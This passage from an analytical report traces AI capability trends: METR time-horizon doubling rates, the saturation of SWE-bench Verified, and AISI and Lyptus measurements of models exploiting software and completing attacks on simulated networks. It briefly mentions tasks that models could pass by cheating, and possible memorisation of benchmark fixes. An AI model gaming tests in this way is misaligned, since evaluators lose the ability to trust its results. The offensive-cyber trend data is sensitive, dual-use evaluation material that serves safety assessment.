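| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 212 days | 171–249 | 3.3× |
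| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6× |
| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1 for the oldest models, then TH1.1 | 197 days | – | 3.6× |
| 2023 to November 2025 | TH1 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6× |
| 2023 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 | 7× |
| 2024 to November 2025 | TH1 | 109 days | – | 10× |
| 2024 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – | 17× |
| Update of November 2026 | includes TH2 | about 3.6 months (110 days) | – | 10× |

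The familiar seven-month doubling time is measured from 2019, and the four-month figure in more recent accounts is measured from 2023, so one doesn't replace the other. The first implies that horizons will grow less than fourfold over a year, while the second implies sevenfold growth.

Much of the difference comes from the trend's start date. On TH1, the horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4 to 9 minutes for GPT-4o, less than one doubling in 14 months. It then rose to 56 minutes in the nine months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than two and a half doublings. A trend that begins in 2024 leaves out most of the slower period. Part of the later rise was also between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve is flat, so the 89-day figure may somewhat overstate the pace of improvement.

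The measured rate of improvement also depends on the choice of tasks. For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to pass by cheating. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. Between those two models, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the old set of tasks and 5.9 times on the new set. GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4, so the implied doubling time fell from 188 days to 148.

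METR also switched to different software for running the tests and checked whether the switch was responsible. On the old tasks, it lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. On the new tasks, the three models that METR tested with both sets of software had almost the same horizons with each, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. METR concluded that the software played a small part and that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because METR had no strict rule for selecting them.

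METR considers TH1.1 the better set. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 14 in TH1, which narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. The top of that interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. However, the human times for these long tasks became less certain, because people had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions, compared with 6 of the 14 in TH1.

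The two estimates of the doubling time since 2019, 196 and 197 days, share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. METR could not easily rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both trends use the same old measurements for those models, and these set the early end of each trend line. Most of the tasks used to measure the later models are also the same.

### What did the November 2026 update add?

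By the spring of 2026, METR needed harder tasks more than better statistics. The update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

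The two figures fit with the earlier series. A horizon of 12 hours in February that doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. This is only a rough check, because the 12 hours and the work week come from different tasks. The estimates of doubling time also cover different tasks and periods, so 3.6 months does not by itself show a speed-up from "four months" or a slowdown from the 89 days measured since 2024.

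Timing a skilled person on a week-long task is expensive, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates, according to Faisal. This adds to the risk that errors in the times for the longest tasks distort the doubling time.

The update also includes an index called MCI, which uses a separate modelling method from time horizons. If MCI resembles the ability scores that Nguyen and Fithian calculated, it doesn't depend on human completion times, which would help where most of those times are guesses.

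The open-ended tasks, on which models do less well, can't simply join the same trend line, since people have to judge the results.

### SWE-bench Verified, from a third to nearly everything

Most AI developers report benchmark scores rather than time horizons when they announce a new model. For about 18 months, the main coding benchmark was SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 because many tasks in the original SWE-bench had vague bug reports or tests that rejected good fixes. OpenAI asked 93 software developers to screen a sample of the tasks and kept 500.

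| Date | Model | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33% | 67% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 49% | 51% |
| Early April 2025 | best available | 64% | 36% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 75% | 25% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 19% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 94% | 6% |

Developers reported most of these scores themselves, each with its own scaffold, so small differences mean little. The April 2025 figure comes from a comment under the forum post by tdo, which also gives the 75% for August.

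Between August and November 2025 the best score rose by only six points. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. It found serious faults in 82 of them (about 59%). Some hidden tests required a particular function name that was not in the bug report, and others checked for features that the report had not asked for, so a good repair could still fail.

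OpenAI's other concern was contamination, meaning that the answers were in a model's training data. The original repairs are public, and OpenAI found that leading models from three developers, including its own GPT-5.2, could reproduce some of them or other details that should not have been available to them. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

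Two months later Mythos Preview scored 94%, even though 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so Mythos Preview must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. It may have correctly predicted what the project's maintainers would have written, or it may have memorised their fixes. Anthropic said that the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 remained when the company excluded tasks that showed signs of memorisation. That supports a real improvement, but it doesn't show that the 94% score measures it accurately.

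### Why percentage points mislead

If a model improves from 90% to 95% on a benchmark of 500 tasks, its failures fall by half, from 50 to 25, and someone who has to find and fix them has half as much to do. The same five-point gain from 50% to 55% reduces failures by only a tenth, from 250 to 225.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified show the same pattern. The rise from 33% to 49% in 2024 was 16 points and removed about a quarter of the failures. The later rise from 81% to 94% would look smaller on a chart, at 13 points, but it removed about two thirds of the remaining failures.

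METR's curve gives another way to see this. With the slope that fits GPT-5, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 1.8. On a benchmark whose tasks are all about the same length, one doubling would then have these effects:

| Score before | Score after one doubling | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 14 points |
| 90% | 94% | 4 points |
| 98% | 99% | 1 point |

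The model improves by the same amount in each row, but near 100% its score barely rises, and a few faulty tasks would be enough to hide that rise completely. So a flattening line on an old benchmark is poor evidence that progress has slowed.

Counting failures can also mislead when only 6% of the tasks remain unsolved and many of those may be faulty. Halving the failures could then mean that a model has become much better at programming, or that it has become better at guessing what faulty tests require. A benchmark is useful in the middle of its range, where most tasks can be solved by some models but not all.

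### The benchmarks that came after

Each of the main successors to SWE-bench Verified makes the work harder in a different way. SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI published in September 2025, keeps the format but uses larger repairs, often spread over several files, and draws some of its tasks from private code. At first, the best models solved about 23% of its public tasks. By April 2026, about seven months later, Anthropic reported 53% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 78% for Mythos Preview.

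Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can finish a job from the command line, such as compiling a program or configuring a server. On version 2.0, Anthropic reported 65% for Opus 4.6 and 82% for Mythos Preview. By September, OpenAI was listing Terminal-Bench 4.0 among the tests in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Scores on version 4.0 can't be compared with those on version 2.0 because the tasks are different.

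In Epoch AI's MirrorCode, an agent has to write a whole program rather than make small repairs. It can run an existing program but can't read its source code, and the new program has to behave in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, which Epoch guessed would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. METR put the same model's horizon at 12 hours. The two results are compatible, since a horizon is an average over varied tasks and rebuilding a program is unusually well suited to AI. The original program fully specifies what the new one should do, and the agent can compare the two as often as it needs to.

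By autumn 2026, combined indices offered a more current comparison than any of these tests alone. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives scores on the company's Coding Agent Index as of September 3. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 70, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 all scored about 67. Each model ran in its own developer's scaffold, so the index compares products as customers would use them, and the three-point difference could come from the scaffolds rather than the models.

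### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis ran both on the same tests at maximum effort, Epoch AI scored both on its index, and OpenAI compared them on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index | 65 | 67 |
| Tokens used on that index | about 3 times as many | – |
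| Intelligence Index (many kinds of task) | 61 | 61 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% in about 75 minutes per task | 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task |

GPT-6 Astra scored only two points higher on coding than its predecessor, but it used a third as many tokens. The cost of a coding task stayed about the same because OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token. The coding score doesn't measure this improvement in token efficiency, which could also help GPT-6 Astra do better than its predecessor on long tasks when both have the same limited token budget.

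The newer model did slightly worse on some tests. Artificial Analysis found drops of two to three points, which could be noise, on SciCode (Python problems from the sciences), a test of reasoning over long documents, and a customer support test. The drop of about 80 points on GDPval-AA, which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations, is harder to dismiss, although those points are on a scale like chess ratings and are not percentages. GPT-6 Astra gained about as much on a different test of long office projects.

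A new model can lead the field overall without advancing the frontier in coding. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch's index, and OpenAI described it as state of the art in software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The Coding Agent Index also ranked Claude Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra.

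A modest gain from one release to the next is consistent with METR's trend, since two months is only a little over half a doubling at a rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 in November, continued in the same direction as the previous one. OpenAI says both GPT-6.2 models give better results on demanding tasks while using fewer output tokens.

Anthropic's releases were similarly uneven. Claude Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 but only matched it on the Coding Agent Index. Fable 5.1 then scored about three points higher. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results a program can check. METR based this mainly on what Anthropic told it about the model and on one task, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

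## How fast have models improved at finding and exploiting security weaknesses?

AISI tracks progress in cybersecurity with time horizons, applying METR's method to its own tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an AISI post from May 2026, describes these tasks, which AISI calls its narrow suite. Each is a self-contained problem in which a model has to find a weakness in a program or website and exploit it, meaning use it to do something the owner meant to prevent. Some tasks require reverse engineering, which is working out what a program does without its source code. The longest would take an expert 12 hours. The suite covers only some of the skills that a real attack needs.

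AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks. For the rest, it used experts' estimates of how long the work would take, which it says could be too high or too low.

AISI's horizons look shorter than METR's, partly because AISI reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50%, and stops every attempt after 2.5 million tokens. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. The token cap understates what models can do, but it lets AISI compare old and new models on equal terms. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

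### AISI's doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth in a year rather than almost threefold.

AISI calls this an acceleration, but the two estimates cover different periods. The eight-month trend in AISI's trends report starts in early 2023, when the best models could complete tasks of less than ten minutes, and passes an hour by mid-2025. The 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Leaving out the slow early years shortens a doubling time by itself, as it did in METR's data. AISI had also described eight months as an upper bound, which allowed for faster growth. The trends report used only expert estimates of how long tasks take humans, while the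 May post includes measured times.

Few models have been the best available at any point since late 2024, so one unusual model could change the slope of the trend line. AISI refitted the line with individual models left out, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model can explain the fast rate. This check can't detect errors in the tasks or the human completion times, because every fit uses the same ones.

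Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends. If Sonnet 4.5, at 16 minutes, was typical of the best models in September 2025, a doubling time of 4.7 months would have put the best models at about 40 minutes by the following April. Mythos Preview instead solved every task of eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

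Whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview was ahead depended on which checkpoint of Mythos Preview was tested. At the end of April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). That result suggested OpenAI had caught up within a month, but AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which got stronger results.

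### Too few tasks that models fail

AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview passed all six every time. GPT-5.5 passed five every time, and passed the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap.

An evaluator needs tasks that a model fails to find the length at which its success rate drops to 80%. If a model passes every task up to 12 hours long, its horizon could be 15 hours or 150. AISI's error bars for both models therefore extend very far upward. The task lengths are also uncertain, because people attempted few of these six tasks under timed conditions.

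Adding a few more tasks of the same length would have helped only briefly. An increase from eight hours to 12 is just over half a doubling, which takes less than three months at the rate AISI estimated in February.

AISI has since built harder cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must chain many steps to reach a goal. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. So cyber ability kept growing after the spring, but these results can't be placed on the time horizon chart.

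### The Lyptus study

The main independent estimate comes from a personal project. In mid-2025, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five public cyber benchmarks, with tasks that take humans from half a second to 25 hours. It found that the 50% horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, doubled about every five months, but was only six minutes for the best models.

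*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), a later plan, notes that in this first version each model tried each task only once and the human times relied heavily on AI assistance. All the longer tasks also came from capture-the-flag competitions. Peters and Jack Payne planned to add benchmarks based on flaws in real software, repeat the runs and pay for professional time estimates. Jeremy Miller, a security educator who worked with them, describes the accompanying study of human testers in a conference talk, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks* (Miller, 2026).

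Lyptus Research, a nonprofit that Peters founded, published the new version in spring 2026. It used seven public benchmarks, and ten professional security testers helped set the human times for 291 tasks. Clark (2026) quotes its main results in *Import AI 452*. The 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The two best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

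The jump from six minutes to three hours in well under a year overstates how much models improved. With a five-month doubling time, six minutes would have grown to about 18 over eight months, but Lyptus measured ten times that. Most of the difference probably comes from the human times. Competition records often give the time of the first team to solve a problem, and the fastest team in an international contest needs far less time than an ordinary professional. Using such times shortens every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate, which is why the doubling times in the first and second versions, five and 5.7 months, are so close.

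Lyptus and AISI made several different choices.

| | AISI | Lyptus Research |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | its own, mostly undisclosed | seven public benchmarks |
| Success rate | 80% | 50% |
| Token cap | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Human times | measured for over a third of tasks | set with ten professional testers |
| Newest models in the trend | before Mythos Preview | GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 |
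| Doubling time | 8 months, then 4.7 since late 2024 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |

The doubling time is as long as 9.8 months because it covers about seven years, and few of the doublings came in the years of GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the time horizon in the study rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to roughly three hours for the newest models. That is about eight and a half doublings, or one every ten months.

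Lyptus' doubling time of 5.7 months is still a month longer than AISI's 4.7. This may be partly because Lyptus' shorter period includes Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, which came out in early 2024, while AISI's trend begins with later reasoning models. The tasks also differ, and that alone can shift a doubling time, as it did when METR revised its task set. The success rate is a less likely cause, because AISI's November estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%. The token caps are nearly the same, although a higher cap does lengthen the horizon itself. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Clark also quotes Lyptus as saying that its two newest models were above both of its trend lines, so 5.7 months may already have been too long when the study came out.

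A rough calculation suggests that AISI's 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 and Lyptus' 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6 are consistent once adjusted for success rate and release date. If the ratio between GPT-5's 80% and 50% horizons on METR's tasks also held for Opus 4.6 on Lyptus' tasks, its 3.2 hours at 50% would correspond to about 35 minutes at 80%. Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes at 80%, extended at 4.7 months per doubling to the release of Opus 4.6 in February, gives about 30 minutes. The calculation is crude because it borrows a ratio from a different set of tasks, and such a close match is partly luck.

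Lyptus also measured how quickly these abilities reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best one it tested, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind the closed models. That lag equals one doubling time, so an open-weight model that far behind would have about half the leaders' time horizon. AISI found a similar gap of four to seven months for two more recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

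### Cybench, from 11 minutes to 100%

Cybench shows how quickly a hard cyber test can become useless for comparing the best models. It has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions. *Cybench* (Zhang et al., 2024), published in August 2024, tested eight leading models on these tasks. Without hints, the best model solved only tasks that human teams had finished in 11 minutes or less. The hardest task had taken a human team 24 hours and 54 minutes, or 136 times as long.

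Fifteen months later, according to Peters, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of Anthropic's subset of the tasks on a single attempt. Anthropic later reported 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, about 18 months after the benchmark. It reported 100% again for Mythos Preview in April and now considers the benchmark saturated.

Opus 4.6's perfect score on Cybench doesn't mean that it could reliably do any security task that takes a person a day. Lyptus estimated the same model's 50% horizon at just over three hours. Anthropic used a subset of Cybench's tasks and its own setup. The tasks come from competitions that were over by 2024, so some solutions may have been in the training data. Cybench's human times come from those competitions, so they are hard to compare with Lyptus' professional estimates.

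Scores on several other tests rose just as fast. In CVE-Bench, a model tries to exploit serious known flaws in web applications. OpenAI's version gives the model neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. Peters reports that GPT-5 scored 40% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 80% in November. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 93%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. On OpenAI's own set of capture-the-flag tasks, the same three models scored 27%, 76% and 96%.

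OpenAI's set gives a model credit for a task if any of 12 attempts succeeds. This rule is generous, because a model that solves a task on only one attempt in five would get credit for it about 93% of the time. A score near the top of the scale is therefore weak evidence of reliability.

People with no security training have also benefited from these improvements. In a study for RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people had eight hours to solve hard capture-the-flag problems with the best chatbots of August 2025, and even many technical users struggled. RAND now finds that users without cyber expertise can solve all the same problems with agents. This comparison reflects both better models and a change of tool, since agents do the work themselves instead of only giving advice.

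### The harder tests

Newer benchmarks use weaknesses from real software. In CyberGym, the model gets a description of one of 1,507 past flaws and has to write an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. The same input must not crash a repaired version of the program, which shows that the model probably hit the right flaw. In ExploitGym, the model has to go further. It gets a description of one of 898 flaws in web browser code, the Linux operating system and other programs, and has to use the flaw to run code of its own choosing.

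These are the best scores on four of the harder tests, with an earlier or weaker model for comparison where there is one.

| Benchmark | Comparison | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Claude Opus 4.5: 51% | Claude Mythos Preview: 83% |
| ExploitGym | – | Claude Mythos Preview: 157 of 898 (17%) |
| CyScenarioBench | Claude Opus 4.8: 17% | Claude Mythos 5: 37% |
| CyberStrike | – | GPT-5.6 Sol: 31.5% |

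CyberGym is already near its ceiling. LLM Stats, which collects benchmark scores, lists GPT-5.5 at 81.8%, almost level with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the flaws have descriptions too vague to work from, which would limit scores to about 95%, and suggests that the benchmark is probably essentially saturated even below that level. The benchmark's instructions don't make clear that the model must use only the flaw described, so some models may crash a program in a different way and get no credit.

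ExploitGym's low percentage is also misleading, but it understates the model's ability. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code. If 65% do, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of the flaws it could have solved.

The other two tests are less useful for estimating a rate. CyScenarioBench resembles a cyber range, with tasks that a model must complete from start to finish. *CyberStrike* (2026), from the AI company Turing, came out only in August. Most of its 200 tasks involve defence, such as repairing a weakness without breaking the program for ordinary users. A score of 31.5% leaves room to measure later models, but a single round of results can't show how fast models are improving.

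Epoch AI addressed saturation by merging about 15 cyber benchmarks into one scale, a cyber version of its Capabilities Index. The scale can still separate the best models after they reach top scores on the easier tests, because it also includes harder ones. On this scale, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5. AISI's finding that both models beat the old trend therefore doesn't depend on its six long tasks, but the index includes AISI's results, so it isn't fully independent of that finding.

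Epoch's index mostly measures how well models exploit a weakness, often one already described to them. Finding unknown weaknesses is a separate skill, and the best models have saturated every benchmark for it that Epoch knows of. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 to be better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks. The measured rates may therefore describe the skill models are worse at, while how fast they are improving at finding weaknesses is largely unmeasured.

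### Are cyber and software skills growing at the same rate?

AISI recalculated METR's trend at an 80% success rate, starting from o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, so that it could compare the result with its own estimate. In this recalculation, time horizons for software tasks doubled every 4.2 months. AISI's estimate for cyber tasks is close, at 4.7 months, and the range from its check, 4.1 to 5.0 months, includes the software figure.

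The gap between software and cyber is wider in Lyptus' data. Lyptus estimates that cyber horizons have doubled every 5.7 months (about 173 days) since 2024. Over roughly the same period, METR estimated that 50% software horizons doubled every 109 days on its original tasks and every 89 days on the revised set. On these estimates, software horizons doubled about 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast as cyber horizons. Since 2019, the ratio is about 1.5. AISI's comparison is fairer because it matches the success rate and the starting point, but the Lyptus results are a reason not to treat the two rates as identical.

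Similar rates would support the idea that the same general improvements drive both trends, and would make it less likely that the fast cyber trend comes from a quirk of AISI's tasks. But the two trends don't independently confirm each other, because they cover many of the same models with the same method, and METR's "software" tasks include some cybersecurity.

Models may also be less capable at cyber tasks than at coding, even if they are improving at both at the same rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks and 3.2 hours on Lyptus' cyber tasks. If both horizons double every 4.7 months, cyber ability would be about nine months behind coding ability, though Lyptus' small token budget could account for much of that difference.

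Mythos Preview may have broken the pattern. It was far above the trend on AISI's cyber tasks, even though adding it to METR's data shortened the software doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. Its security skills may have improved more than its programming, but the two results are hard to compare because METR's published result is for an early checkpoint, AISI tested a stronger one, and the model had reached the limit of what either set of tasks could measure.

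## Can a model now carry out a whole attack on a network?

A model that can solve every capture-the-flag task may still be unable to attack a company. Each task has one target and one goal, and the model starts afresh on the next one. Taking over a network requires dozens of steps on many machines, each building on what earlier steps found. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, this takes human experts many hours, days or weeks.

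Since April 2026, models have completed whole attacks on small simulated networks, but no human defenders were trying to stop them. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, where the model gets one goal, such as full control of the network, and has to work out the steps itself. It has to choose where to look next, keep track of what it learned hours earlier, and recover when its own mistake closes off a route.

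Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* paper, which introduced the benchmark, reports that models often write code or analyse a network well, then fail when they have to put such tasks in order or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. This could happen once a model overcomes the weakness, because its ability to complete an attack may rise sharply while its single-task scores barely change. Until then, those tests seem to overstate the risk.

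### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to the network, so the results don't show whether it could break in from outside.

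The table gives results for runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | The Last Ones: average steps | The Last Ones: complete runs | Cooling Tower: complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | none of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

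In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Axios reported AISI's first count for GPT-5.5 as two complete runs out of ten, and AISI gave three out of ten in its May post.

The gap between models can look different on a cyber range than on single tasks. On AISI's harder capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 52% of the time and Mythos Preview 69%, according to The Decoder. On the range called The Last Ones, GPT-5.4 didn't finish in any of its ten runs.

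The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so we can't infer much from this about how well it could attack industrial equipment. The later checkpoint got through, and it also finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first. But ten runs is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, the later one would still finish this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

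### More tokens, more steps

AISI allows 40 times as many tokens on The Last Ones as on its narrow suite, and most models get further as they use more. But how much the extra tokens help depends on the model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes an AISI chart in which the line for GPT-4o flattens early, while the lines for the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens.

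*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) checked whether five models' performance had levelled off by 100 million tokens. GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 after completing few steps and the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview after completing most of them.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as levelling off only if its score grew by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured between 50 million and 100 million tokens. Each model had five runs of 32 steps, so one extra step in one run would have exceeded that limit. Mythos Preview met this test, so it must have made no progress in the second half of its budget. AISI had said in May that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent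 models. That fits the three models in the middle better than it fits Mythos Preview, whose runs had apparently either finished or got stuck.

Different token budgets also complicate comparisons over time. AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at most 10 million tokens per run. Comparing their results with a newer model's average at 100 million would mix the effect of a better model with that of a larger budget.

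### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose an attack has n steps and a model passes each one with probability p. If the steps are independent, meaning that success on one doesn't affect the chance of success on the next, the model completes the whole attack with probability pⁿ. For 32 steps, this gives:

| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
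| 95% | 19% |
| 97% | 38% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A model that improves from 90% to 99% on each step goes from almost never finishing the whole chain to finishing it nearly three times in four, though its score on a test of single steps rises only nine points. Applied to Mythos Preview's results, the same formula gives a success rate of 96.3% per step for three complete runs out of ten, and 98.4% for the later checkpoint's six out of ten. This would mean the later checkpoint failed less than half as often on each step.

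Recovering from mistakes has a similarly large effect. Suppose each try at a step works half the time, but the model notices when it fails and can try again. With three tries per step, it passes 87.5% of the steps and completes the chain about 1% of the time. With seven, it passes 99.2% and completes the chain 78% of the time. Each try uses tokens, which helps explain why higher token limits make such a difference.

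The formula can be badly wrong because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. A model that always passes 31 of 32 steps and always fails the other has an average success rate of 97%. The formula gives it a 38% chance of finishing, but its true chance is zero. A model whose failures are concentrated in a few bad runs, however, will finish more often than the formula predicts.

The results on The Last Ones suggest that some steps are much harder than others. If every step were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, an average of 16 completed steps would mean a success rate of about 95% per step. About one in five of Claude Opus 4.6's runs should then have reached the end, but none of the ten did, which would happen by chance roughly 9% of the time. A more natural explanation would be that a few hard steps stopped most of the runs. That would also match METR's finding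 that models tend to pass a given task every time or never.

### Zero Energy

AISI planted weaknesses in The Last Ones for models to find. In April, AISI said that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart, and it began building harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted attack route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

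*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software, which watches individual machines for signs of an attack. AISI told the model only its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research section.

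AISI published the results on December 1, 2026.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem prevented a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

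AISI reports that both successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the token cap on AISI's narrow suite, so a test with that cap could not have detected this ability.

Two models already solved the Zero Energy range every time when AISI published it, so its pass rate can't show further improvement. The models still differ in time and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra taking a little over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and costing about two fifths as much. Some of that difference may reflect how fast OpenAI's computers ran each model and what OpenAI charged per token, but the hours an attack takes matter to a defender whatever the cause.

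### From no runs to every run

The success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, which came out about two months later. Other tests show a much smaller difference. GPT-6 Astra scored only a few points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Coding Agent Index. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on FrontierCyber, a set of security challenges on real systems. GPT-6 Astra did better at the easy, medium and hard levels, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level.

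If one model always reaches a range's single goal and another never does, the first is more capable at that task, but the gap between them could be small or large. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, also wrote that it had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

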